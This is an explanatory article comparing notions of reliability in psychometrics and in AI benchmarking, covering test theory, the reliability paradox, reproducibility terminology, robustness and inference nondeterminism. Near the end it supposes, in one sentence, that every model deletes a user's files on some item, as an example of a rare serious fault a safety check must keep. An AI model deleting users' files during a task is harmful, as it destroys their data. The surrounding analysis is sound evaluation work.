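# Reliability in psychometrics and in machine-learning benchmarking

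## What "reliable" means in testing and in computing

Psychologists define the reliability of a test differently from how engineers define the reliability of a machine. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models to compare them. Because it is a test that runs as software, both definitions apply to some extent, and readers can take a developer's claim that a new benchmark is reliable in either sense.

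A psychometrician (a specialist in psychological measurement) would look at the differences between the models' scores and ask whether the models that come out ahead would stay ahead with other questions, another grader, or on another day. If not, the ranking is partly luck. A computer scientist would more likely download the code and check whether it reproduces the published numbers, or reword the prompts and check whether the models still perform well. A benchmark can pass one kind of check and fail the other. If five models answer every question correctly, anyone can reproduce that result, but the benchmark has failed as a measuring instrument because its scores don't distinguish between the models.

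### Models by items

Both kinds of check start from the same data. Researchers give every model every item (a single question or task) and record 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here is a small invented example with five models and six items.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| M2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
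| M3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| M4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| M5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows are the objects of measurement, the things the scores should tell apart. A run is one complete administration of the items to a model. Psychometricians use the word facet for any condition of the measurement that could have been different: the choice of items, the wording of the prompt, the run, or the judge, who may be a person or another language model (a model judge). A leaderboard usually keeps only the last column, so its readers can't see, for example, that M1 and M2 would tie without item 6.

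What counts as a row is less obvious for AI models than for people. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) asked whether a fine-tuned model is the same "person" as its predecessor, and whether a prompt that assigns a persona creates a new one. It suggested using the variance to decide. If a model's answers vary little between settings, they would be treated as one person's repeated answers, and if they vary a lot, the settings would be treated as a population. The paper gave no threshold for "a lot". The choice affects the statistics. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, lists among the common errors treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow.

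### True scores and error

Classical test theory, the oldest body of theory about test scores, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, the total in the last column. T is the true score, defined as the average that the same model would get over endlessly many independent administrations of the test. E is the error, whatever separates this particular score from that average. The theory assumes that errors average zero and have no correlation with true scores, so the variances add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Measurement reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

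reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Nobody can observe T, but inventing it for the five models shows how the ratio works.

| Model | Observed score X | True score T | Error E |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| M2 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| M3 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| M4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| M5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both X and T average 3. Squaring each model's distance from the average and dividing the sum by five gives Var(X) = 2.0 and Var(T) = 1.2. The errors account for the other 0.8. Measurement reliability is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.60, so two fifths of the variance on this leaderboard is noise. The noise also ranks M2 above M3, although M3 has the higher true score.

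The numerator depends on which models are in the comparison. Take five other models whose errors are just as large, with a variance of 0.8, but whose true scores lie close together, with a variance of 0.2. Reliability on the same six items drops to 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.20. A reliability coefficient therefore describes a test as used on a certain group, and for a single model on its own it has no meaning. (Psychologists know a version of the problem as the reliability paradox: tasks that affect everyone alike are poor at telling people apart.)

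*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, observes that benchmarks superficially resemble classical tests, since both average the scores on a set of items, and it expects benchmarks to be highly reliable because they have so many items. More items do average out more error, but they don't create true differences between the models. Even a very long benchmark can saturate, meaning that the models being compared get nearly every item right and Var(T) shrinks towards zero.

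### Four ways to estimate it

Since T is out of sight, psychometricians repeat some part of the measurement and see how much the scores move. Four forms are usual:

- Test-retest reliability: give the same models the same items on another occasion and correlate the two sets of scores.
- Parallel-forms reliability: give them a second, equivalent set of items and correlate the scores on the two sets.
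- Internal consistency: within one administration, see how far the items order the models in the same way.
- Inter-rater reliability: have several raters score the same answers and measure their agreement.

The four forms can give different numbers for one benchmark, because each lets a different facet vary and so includes different things in E. A reliability figure therefore means little unless its author names the form. For example, if the five models always return the same answer to the same prompt, a retest with identical items will show no error, but a second set of items may still change the ranking.

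Writers on AI have adopted the four forms, but not always with the same meanings. For test-retest, Wang and colleagues would give the test to an AI system several times. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for judging question-and-answer benchmarks, uses the term more narrowly, for the consistency of a metric on the same outputs at different times. A benchmark with a deterministic scoring script would pass this narrower check however erratic the models were. The meaning of parallel forms also varies. Lin applies the term to reworded prompts with the same meaning, whereas *SPHERE* (2025), an evaluation card for systems that people and AI use together, uses the heading "equivalence" for whether results agree across versions of the evaluation.

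Wang and colleagues describe internal consistency as the expectation that a highly able system does well on all the items, which is stricter than the idea requires. In the table above, only M1 solves item 6. That item is hard, but it agrees with the totals because M1 has the highest score. Item 5 is just as hard, but it disagrees with the totals because only M2 solves it, though M1 has a higher total.

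### Reliability and validity

A test is valid to the extent that it measures what its makers say it measures. Low reliability limits validity, and the reason is short enough to derive. Let Y be something that the benchmark ought to predict, such as how satisfied users are with each model. Error has no connection with Y, so X and T have the same covariance with Y. To turn a covariance into a correlation one divides by the standard deviations, and X, which contains the error, has the larger one. Hence

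corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

Even if true scores correlate perfectly with Y, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. In Lin's example, a reliability of 0.40 limits the correlation to about 0.63. For the five models above, with a reliability of 0.60, the limit is 0.77. Measurement error in Y lowers the observed correlation further. Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the common range for established human instruments and reports that many measurements of language models fall well below it under realistic conditions. That finding concerns personality inventories and similar psychological tests, so it does not directly apply to mathematics or coding benchmarks.

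A measure must be reliable to be accurate, but reliability alone is not enough. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high gives consistent readings and ranks patients correctly by temperature. Its measurement reliability can be perfect, because adding a constant to every score does not change the variance, yet every reading is wrong. Similarly, an answer key that gives every model one free point would make all the benchmark scores wrong without reducing their reliability.

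An error that recurs every time but differs between models is worse than a constant one, because it can change the ranking. If M1 saw some of the items during training, its advantage will recur in every run and with every rater, so by the definition above it is part of T. "True score" is an unfortunate name for T, because it means the average that the procedure would produce, whatever that average reflects. Lin makes the same point about biases that models pick up from their training text, which can leave test-retest reliability high while the scores remain invalid. Lin also gives a second thermometer example, in which a clinical thermometer placed in boiling water shows a stable maximum reading that tells us little about the water.

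Prompts can threaten either validity or reliability. According to Wang and colleagues, a persona prompt that consistently raises performance threatens validity because it may bring in a second ability that nobody meant to measure. They consider paraphrases that scatter the scores around an unchanged average a threat to reliability. In 2023, they were unsure which prompts have which effect.

### Getting the same result again

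In computing, people more often discuss whether someone can obtain a result a second time. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers that pass such a check. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives the current definitions. "Results Reproduced" means that a different team obtained the measurement with the same experimental setup, which for computational work means the author's own artifacts, such as code and data. "Results Replicated" means that a different team obtained it with artifacts it developed entirely on its own. Both definitions include the phrase "with stated precision", so the second result need not be identical, but someone has to state how close it must be. Another term, repeatability, applies when a team repeats its own computation with its own setup.

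Until 2020 ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. The history is in Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*. ACM had taken its first definitions from the experimental sciences, where repeatability is the scatter among one analyst's measurements in quick succession with the same glassware, and reproducibility is the scatter when different staff in different laboratories follow the same method. Chemists write the relation as

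s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

where s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation, s_r the repeatability standard deviation, and s_L² the variance due to differences between laboratories. This is bookkeeping of the same kind as Var(T) + Var(E), except that every term in it is error. Computational scientists had meanwhile picked up the opposite habit from Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist, who in the early 1990s used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same data, a job that he thought a clerk could do.

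After discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, ACM swapped the two definitions to match usage in other fields. It labeled the old badges version 1.0 and those issued from mid-May 2020 version 1.1, and did not change badges already awarded. A "Results Replicated" badge from April 2020 therefore means the same thing as a "Results Reproduced" badge from June 2020.

The change did not settle usage in AI. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen, 2026) cites a survey by Raff and colleagues, which found that 45% of the machine-learning papers it covered used reproducibility, repeatability and replicability interchangeably. Snelleman and colleagues reject ACM's definition as too strict for their purposes. They call a study reproducible if independent investigators can draw the same conclusions from it by following its documentation,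 even with different code or data. *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* splits ACM's terms further, because in machine learning the data and the code can change separately.

This distinction matters in practice for benchmarks. One laboratory may rewrite the scoring code and keep the six items, while another keeps the code and writes six new items, and success in the first case is not evidence about the second. The word "replicability" can cover all of these cases if the writer specifies who repeats the evaluation, what they may change, and which result should recur. For example, if a second laboratory scores the five models at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, it has replicated their order but none of their original scores.

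### Holding up under change, and over time

Robustness and operational reliability describe the AI system, whereas the earlier senses described a test or a published result. The usual wording comes from *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising the framework. NIST quotes an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary that gives some terms more than one definition because technical domains use them differently.

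Robustness means that a system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST extends this to unanticipated uses and says that a system in an unexpected setting should also limit potential harm to people. In the same vocabulary, reliability is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time interval and under given conditions. This is operational reliability, which is what engineers mean by a reliable pump and what most discussions of reliable AI agents refer to. It requires a time interval and a definition of failure but no second system for comparison, so M1 alone can have it.

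Some terms can mislead people who read both literatures. An "item" is the product in the engineering definition but a question in a benchmark. NIST gives "generalizability" as another name for robustness, while psychometricians use it for a way of computing measurement reliability with several facets at once. Validation, which NIST takes from the quality standard ISO 9000, means objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, whereas validity in psychometrics concerns what a score means.

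The same observation can count as error in one discipline and as a finding in the other. Lin describes work by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling the options of a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that GPT models had expressed. A researcher measuring moral preferences has to treat the labels as a source of error and either average over them or hold them constant, but for someone deciding whether to deploy the model, the reversal is important information about the model itself. Wang and colleagues leave open whether to revise the items or improve the system when items give unreliable scores for an AI system. The answer depends on whether the benchmark is meant to compare abilities or to certify behaviour.

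### Where the senses part

Recent papers on AI evaluation define reliability in different ways. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) groups robustness and reliability together, as stability under noise and shifts in the data, and lists reproducibility separately. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) places repeated runs, paraphrases, random seeds, tool settings and the passage of time under reliability. In *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, psychometric reliability means that measures are "replicable and consistent". None of these definitions includes the spread of scores between models, which is needed to compute the ratio Var(T) / Var(X).

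Wang and colleagues wrote that psychometric reliability "goes beyond the scope" of replicability and robustness in computer science because it also examines inconsistency among test items, raters, and datasets or parts of them. They equate replicability with the stability of a system's performance over repeated runs of the same test. Replicability in this sense corresponds to test-retest reliability but does not cover the other three psychometric forms. Their claim is fair as a remark about kinds of measurement error, but psychometric reliability does not include the engineering notion, because none of its forms covers failures during a month of service.

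Snelleman and colleagues rated 918 AI papers on five dimensions of how demanding they would be to reproduce, and had volunteers rate 46 of the papers a second time. Agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.97 for code documentation and 0.54 for the expertise a reader would need. They dropped the expertise ratings from the later analysis. Rerunning their analysis on the original ratings would have produced the same expertise figures every time, without revealing that two careful readers disagreed.

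The table sets the senses side by side. "The test" is shorthand for the test as used on a particular group of models.

| Sense | What one repeats | What may change | What must stay the same | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement reliability, test-retest | The run, with the same items | The occasion | The differences between models | The test |
| Measurement reliability, parallel forms | The test, in an equivalent version | The items | The differences between models | The test |
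| Measurement reliability, internal consistency | The comparison of models, item by item | The item or subset of items | The order of the models | The test |
| Measurement reliability, inter-rater | The scoring of the same answers | The rater or model judge | The scores given to each answer | The test, including its scoring |
| Replicability, same team and setup (ACM: repeatability) | The evaluation | The occasion | The result, within a stated precision | The result |
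| Replicability, new team, same setup (ACM since 2020: reproduced) | The evaluation, with the authors' artifacts | The team and location | The result, within a stated precision | The result |
| Replicability, new team and setup (ACM since 2020: replicated) | The evaluation, with independent artifacts | The team, code, data and equipment | The result, within a stated precision | The result |
| Robustness | The task | Inputs and circumstances, including unexpected ones | The level of performance | The system |
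| Operational reliability | The system's ordinary work | Time, within the given conditions | Performance as required, without failure | The system |

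## Choosing which kind of reliability a benchmark needs

A benchmark can be reliable in one of these senses and unreliable in another, so its builder has to decide which kind of reliability the scores need. Psychologists faced the same problem when they compared individuals using laboratory tasks that experimenters had long trusted.

### The reliability paradox

In the Stroop task, participants name the ink colour of a word and take longer when the word names a different colour. When several laboratories ran the same set of experiments, the Stroop effect appeared in every attempt. Experimenters call such an effect reliable. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, asked whether such tasks also rank individuals consistently, as psychometricians require.

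They gave seven classic tasks to students in two sessions three weeks apart. The 50 students in the first study and the 62 in the second did the Stroop task and three other tests of self-control, and the 42 in the third study did three tests of attention and perception. To measure consistency between sessions, they used an intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + error variance + variance between sessions)

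Between-session variance comes from a shift that everyone shares, such as faster responses after practice. Error variance arises when some people's scores rise between sessions while others fall.

| Task | Measure | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Navon (large letters made of small ones) | Extra errors on the small letters when the large one conflicts | .82 |
| Go/no-go (press a key for most letters, hold back for one) | Failures to hold back | .76 and .76 |
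| Posner (react to a target after a cue that is usually right) | Time saved by a correct cue | .70 |
| Stroop | Slowing when word and colour conflict | .60 and .66 |
| Flanker (report an arrow's direction, ignoring its neighbours) | Slowing when the neighbours point the other way | .40 and .57 |
| Stop-signal (abandon a response at a tone) | Estimated time needed to stop | .36 and .49 |
| SNARC (judge whether a digit is above or below five) | Time saved when small numbers go with the left hand | .22 |
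| Navon | Faster responses to large letters than to small ones | 0 |

The last row is the most striking. The advantage for large letters was highly robust and about the same size in each session, yet it gave no information about which students would show more of it next time. The students were not impossible to tell apart, since an impulsivity questionnaire that they also filled in had reliabilities of .70 to .91. (The .82 at the top owes something to one unusual participant, without whom it drops to .74.)

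The explanation is that the variance between people is the numerator of the ICC but part of the denominator in a t-test, which experimenters usually use to check that an average effect differs from zero. Suppose that two tasks each slow people by 60 milliseconds on average, that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, and that 40 people take each task. On the first task, people's true effects have a standard deviation of only 5 milliseconds, so the t-value is 24 but the reliability is 25 / (25 + 225) = 0.10. On the second, the true effects have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, so the t-value falls to 11 and the reliability rises to 900 / (900 + 225) = 0.80. Experimenters who keep the tasks with the clearest effects therefore tend to keep those on which people differ least.

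Subtracting one score from another can lower reliability even when it reduces error. The flanker score is the difference between a person's times on conflicting and on matching trials. In the first study, its error was 15 milliseconds, against 32 and 24 for the two times, but its reliability was .40, against .66 and .74. If we ignore changes between sessions, these figures imply a true spread between people of about 12 milliseconds for the difference and 40 or more for each of the two times. Subtracting reduced the error, but it reduced the true differences between students by a larger proportion.

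### Later replies

Real changes in people over the three weeks cannot be the main cause of the poor reliability, because Hedge and colleagues found similarly poor reliability for most of the key measures when they compared halves of a single session. In *Rethinking the Reliability Paradox*, Haaf also found that individual performance was surprisingly stable once there were enough trials. Haaf sees the small differences between people as a result of the same consistency that makes the group effect replicate, and prefers the term "reliability corollary".

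Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, also denies that there is a paradox. "Reliability" can mean either the amount of noise in a measurement or the size of that noise relative to the differences between people. The power of a t-test depends on the sum of the noise variance and the variance between people, whereas a reliability coefficient depends on their ratio, and neither can be calculated from the other. Krajcsi adds that nobody yet knows whether robust tasks are usually unreliable, because the studies that report the pattern have mostly used tasks with difference scores.

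Other researchers think the usual calculation understates reliability because it averages each person's trials and then treats the average as exact. If σ² is the trial-to-trial variance and a person does L trials in each condition, the difference between the two averages has a noise variance of 2σ²/L. A hierarchical model fits everyone's individual trials together, so it can estimate how well true effects would correlate between sessions without that noise. Snijder, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, applied both methods to a battery of self-control tasks. Reliability looked poor on traditional measures, but the hierarchical models gave good to excellent test-retest reliability in almost all tasks and conditions. Correlations between different tasks stayed low under both methods.

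The higher reliability figures from hierarchical models describe the true effects, so a researcher who uses plain averages still has all the noise that the model removed. *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed*, a reply to advocates of these models, accepts them as useful but argues that researchers must still check the form of reliability their question requires. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* cites simulations in which ICCs were too high when calculated from individual estimates produced by a joint model of both sessions. Similarly, a better statistical model can show that the tested models' abilities are stable, but it won't make a leaderboard based on plain averages any less noisy.

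### Three invented benchmarks

Benchmark A gives identical scores on every run because each model returns the same answers and a fixed script scores them. But the true differences between the models have a variance of 0.25, and the choice of items adds an error variance of 1.0, so measurement reliability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.0) = 0.20. A retest with the same items would not reveal the error from item choice. If true scores and errors follow normal distributions, the higher-scoring of two models picked at random is the better one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

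Scores on Benchmark B have a run-to-run variance of 4 and an error variance of 1 from the items. The variance between models is much larger, at 100, so reliability is 100 / 105 = 0.95, and the higher-scoring of two models is the better one 93% of the time. But a single score is hard to replicate, because two runs of the same model land within a point of each other only about 28% of the time.

Five models score 84, 82, 80, 78 and 76% on Benchmark C. When someone rewords the questions without changing their meaning, every model loses 20 percentage points. The ranking stays the same and the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but robustness is poor. A customer who needs at least 70% would accept all five models on the first wording and none on the second. The ICC that Hedge and colleagues used counts a shared shift as error. Calculated across wordings instead of sessions, it is 0.05. Without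 the shift in the denominator, it is 1.00.

Real benchmarks differ in similar ways. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (*Signal and Noise*, 2025) studied how well small language models predict which training data will suit a larger one. They checked whether small models trained on 25 different collections of text ranked in the same order as larger models trained on the same collections. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst model, and noise as the variation in a model's score over the last stretch of its training, both relative to the average score. HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, was low in both, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, was high in both. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether the order would hold at the larger size, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither quantity did so alone. A developer who had looked only for steady scores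 would therefore have chosen badly. The parallel with A and B is loose, because the noise here comes from training and not from items or repeated runs.

### The spread of the models compared

A reliability coefficient depends on which models are compared, so even Benchmark B's 0.95 does not hold for every buyer. If a buyer compared only the newest models, with a true variance of 2 and the same error variance of 5, the coefficient would be 2 / 7 = 0.29.

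Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* by running ten tools for detecting occupational gender bias on ten leading models. They also found a counterpart of the reliability paradox. Eight of the tools showed bias clearly different from zero, but the tools were less reliable at ranking the models. When the researchers split each tool's items into halves and compared how the two halves ranked the models, split-half reliability was at most .57 for any tool, even after correcting for the halves' shorter length.

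They then added six older or smaller models to the panel.

| Tool | Statistic | Ten leading models | With six weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Split-half reliability | .39 | .71 |
| BiasLab | Split-half reliability | .11 | .22 |
| OpinionQA | Split-half reliability | .04 | .13 |
| BBQ | Share of variance lying between models | .005 | .108 |

BBQ contains questions that the given text leaves open, and the leading models nearly always gave the neutral answer, "unknown". The weaker models more often chose the stereotyped answer. The uncertainty is very large because each tool has only 12 to 40 items (for Marked Personas on the original panel, the interval runs from −.20 to .97), and the two most reliable tools were missing from the second comparison. The results are still in the direction the formula predicts. However, adding models did not make the tools' rankings agree,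 which suggests that the tools measure different things.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same dependence in benchmarks that use model judges. Across 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt set-up, differences between systems accounted for roughly 4 to 19% of the variance in the judges' scores, depending on the question set. Across only the ten current frontier models, the share was 1.9 to 4.2% on three of the four sets.

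A developer could therefore inflate the coefficient by adding a few obsolete models to the panel. Readers need a coefficient calculated on models about as close in performance as the ones they are comparing, and it needs recalculating as new models replace old ones. A low coefficient among close competitors doesn't prove that the items are bad, because the models may be about equally good, in which case the result should be reported as a tie.

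### From the decision to the estimate

A benchmark builder can start choosing a kind of reliability by naming the decision the scores will be used for. Ranking models requires stable differences between their scores. Approving a model for use requires a stable score that can be compared with a cut-off. Guey and colleagues' results show why it matters exactly which decision is named. Their tools were good enough to decide whether the models as a group are biased, but not to decide which model to buy on grounds of fairness.

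The next choice is the object of measurement. This is easy to get wrong for AI agents, because an agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks from one public leaderboard. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete agents, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models from the same data. If a model works particularly well with one scaffold, that advantage is part of the true score for a company that will install that pair, but it is error for a company that will write its own scaffold.

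The same choice arises with a set of benchmarks. When the aim is to rank models by their average over six benchmarks, *AI Cartography* (2026) treats a model's stable characteristics as true variance and whatever makes its rank change from one benchmark to another as error. Someone who only wants a good programming assistant would divide the variance differently, because a special talent for the programming benchmark is what that person is looking for.

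The remaining step is to list what could vary without changing the decision. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, describes these as the conditions that a researcher considers equally acceptable. It distinguishes random facets, whose levels stand for a larger set, from fixed ones. If any competent language model would do as a rater, the raters are a random facet and their disagreements count as error, but if the researcher will only use one set of raters, the facet is fixed. The same distinction applies to prompts. A company that always sends the same prompt can hold it fixed, but prompts are a random facet for a public leaderboard because the people it serves will all write their own.

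Everything on this list also has to vary in the data. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers a single model judge that scores many responses under a single prompt. An internal-consistency coefficient from such data may be high, but it describes the responses and the scoring criteria together. With only one judge, we cannot estimate how much judges differ.

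Here is how the three choices work out for some common decisions.

| Decision | Object of measurement | What may vary | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best model for new questions of a known kind | The model | Items | Parallel-forms reliability or internal consistency |
| Pick a model on which to build various agents | The model | Tasks and scaffolds | Generalizability coefficient over both |
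| Pick a finished agent to install | The model and scaffold together | Tasks | Generalizability coefficient over tasks |
| Confirm a published score | The published result | Team, computer and run | Replicability within a stated margin |
| Approve a model that must stay above 70% | One model | Wordings and inputs that users may send | Robustness, as the lowest level over those conditions |
| Leave an agent to work unattended | One deployed system | Time and workload, within agreed limits | Operational reliability, as failures over a period |

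A benchmark used for several of these decisions needs several reliability estimates. For Benchmark B, the row for new questions and the row for confirming a score lead to opposite conclusions.

### Revise the items or fix the model?

Wang and colleagues left open whether unstable scores call for better items or a better model. The three invented benchmarks suggest first finding the cause of the low figure. On Benchmark A, the models' answers never change, so the models aren't unstable. The items may be fine too, but there are too few of them to detect such small differences. The options are to add more items or report a tie.

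If answers or scores do change, the scoring method is a third possible cause. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to wording back to the scoring methods. Rigid answer matching, for example, marks a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently. Scores varied much less between prompts and rankings agreed better when a model judged the answers instead, so developers who retrained their models to reduce the variation would have been addressing the wrong problem.

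It therefore makes sense to read a sample of the answers before changing anything. If answers with the same meaning receive different marks, the scorer needs fixing. If the answers differ in meaning because the question can be read in two ways, and competent people would also disagree about how to read it, the item needs rewriting. If the question is clear but the model answers it correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, the model itself is unstable. Wang and colleagues note that people's answers to a personality questionnaire stay consistent when only the phrasing changes, whereas reversing the order of the questions can substantially change a language model's answers. A test that works for people can therefore fail for models even if none of its items are bad.

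Even when inconsistency across wordings is the model's fault, someone ranking models can average over the wordings, but someone approving a model should report the instability. The worst response would be to delete the items that models answer inconsistently. That might well raise the reliability coefficient, but the benchmark would no longer detect a defect that users will encounter.

### Is the psychometric sense the wider one?

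Benchmark A supports the claim by Wang and colleagues that psychometric reliability goes beyond replicability and robustness. It would pass any check that only reruns it, and its weakness appears only when we ask the psychometric question of whether other items would have ranked the models the same way. Hardy and colleagues make a similar point about agents: even if an agent behaves consistently within its own scaffold, its rank can still depend on that scaffold. Existing studies of agent reliability mostly keep the agent fixed and vary the runs, prompts or tools, or introduce failures into its environment. They do not test whether the models would rank the same way with another scaffold.

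Benchmark C counts against the claim because all five models fall below the customer's threshold, yet a coefficient for their ranking is still perfect. Psychometrics does have tools for cut-offs, such as the index Φ(λ), which measures how dependable scores are relative to a pass mark λ. This index is closer to the customer's question than a ranking coefficient is, but someone who knows the work still has to decide what pass mark is good enough for it.

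Rare, serious faults are even harder to account for. If every model deletes the user's files on a particular item, that item has no variance between models and can't help tell them apart. A test developer who keeps only items that separate the test-takers would drop it, though it may be the most important item in a safety check. Averages can also obscure the risk of failure over many tasks. An agent that completes 99% of its tasks, with failures independent of one another, has only about a 13% chance of completing 200 tasks without a failure. It might rank first on a benchmark with a reliability of 0.95, but its owner would still have to plan for failures.

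The claim therefore holds for sources of measurement error, but a high coefficient does not make the other checks unnecessary.

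## Checking that a score can be obtained again

The easiest of these other checks to understand is whether anyone can obtain the same score again. A benchmark builder can test this in four steps, each changing more than the one before.

| Step | What changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze and publish the set-up | Nothing | Settings that nobody had written down |
| 2. Rerun it | The occasion | Random variation between runs |
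| 3. Have others rerun it | Also the team, the computers and the date | Dependence on hardware or provider, and hosted models that have changed |
| 4. Have others rebuild it from the description | Also the evaluation code | Choices in the code that the description leaves out |

Steps 2 to 4 correspond roughly to what ACM calls repeatability, reproduction and replication.

### Freezing the set-up

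The builder first writes down everything that could affect the score, and then keeps it fixed:

- the model's exact version, and the provider or the hardware and software that ran it
- the whole prompt, including any system message
- the decoding settings, such as the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token (a word or part of a word)
- the random seeds
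- the evaluation code and its libraries, at fixed versions
- the version, prompt and settings of the model judge, if there is one

A benchmark's name does not specify these details. Epoch AI, a research group, compared four public codebases for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. All four use the same questions, but each gives the model different instructions, and their default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

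The name of a model may not be enough either, because providers often redirect a general name to their newest version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to.

Publishing the models' raw answers is also worthwhile. Another team can then rescore them without rerunning the models, and so distinguish differences in scoring from differences in the answers.

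### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token, the same prompt often produces different answers. Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Horace He added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

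A server can give different outputs for the same request because the batch size varies. It processes several users' requests together, and its low-level programs, called kernels, split up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The server would give the same outputs for the same set of requests, but a user can't control what others send. Many people instead blame the processor cores of the graphics chip (GPU), which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. But when Horace He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was exactly the same every time.

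The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then be different. He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same every time, but then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

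The remedy is to use kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software runs more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after He improved one of the kernels. SGLang, another program for serving models, has also added a deterministic mode. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), all 50 trials in each test gave the same output in this mode, while the normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs.

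This helps only people who run the model themselves, and only while they keep the same machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also affect the answers, especially for reasoning models, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Users of hosted models have to accept some variation. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), says that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

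Setting the temperature to zero helps more on some tasks than on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often model judges changed their verdicts when asked again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Setting the temperature to zero may not make agents' scores any more repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two scaffolds on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They ran each pair ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at zero. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was no lower at temperature zero for any of the six pairs. The temperature also affected how many tasks were solved. With one scaffold, the model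 DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Choosing temperature zero only to make scores repeatable may therefore mean testing a weaker system than people would want to use.

### Rerunning it

Since some variation will remain, the builder needs to measure it. Suppose that five runs of the frozen set-up score 70.2, 71.0, 69.4, 70.6 and 69.8. The mean is 70.2, and the runs differ from it by 0, 0.8, −0.8, 0.4 and −0.4. Then

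standard deviation = √[(0² + 0.8² + 0.8² + 0.4² + 0.4²) / 4] = √0.40 = 0.63

standard error of the mean = 0.63 / √5 = 0.28

The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, and the standard error describes the uncertainty in the average of five. With five runs, a 95% interval multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives an average of 70.2 ± 0.8.

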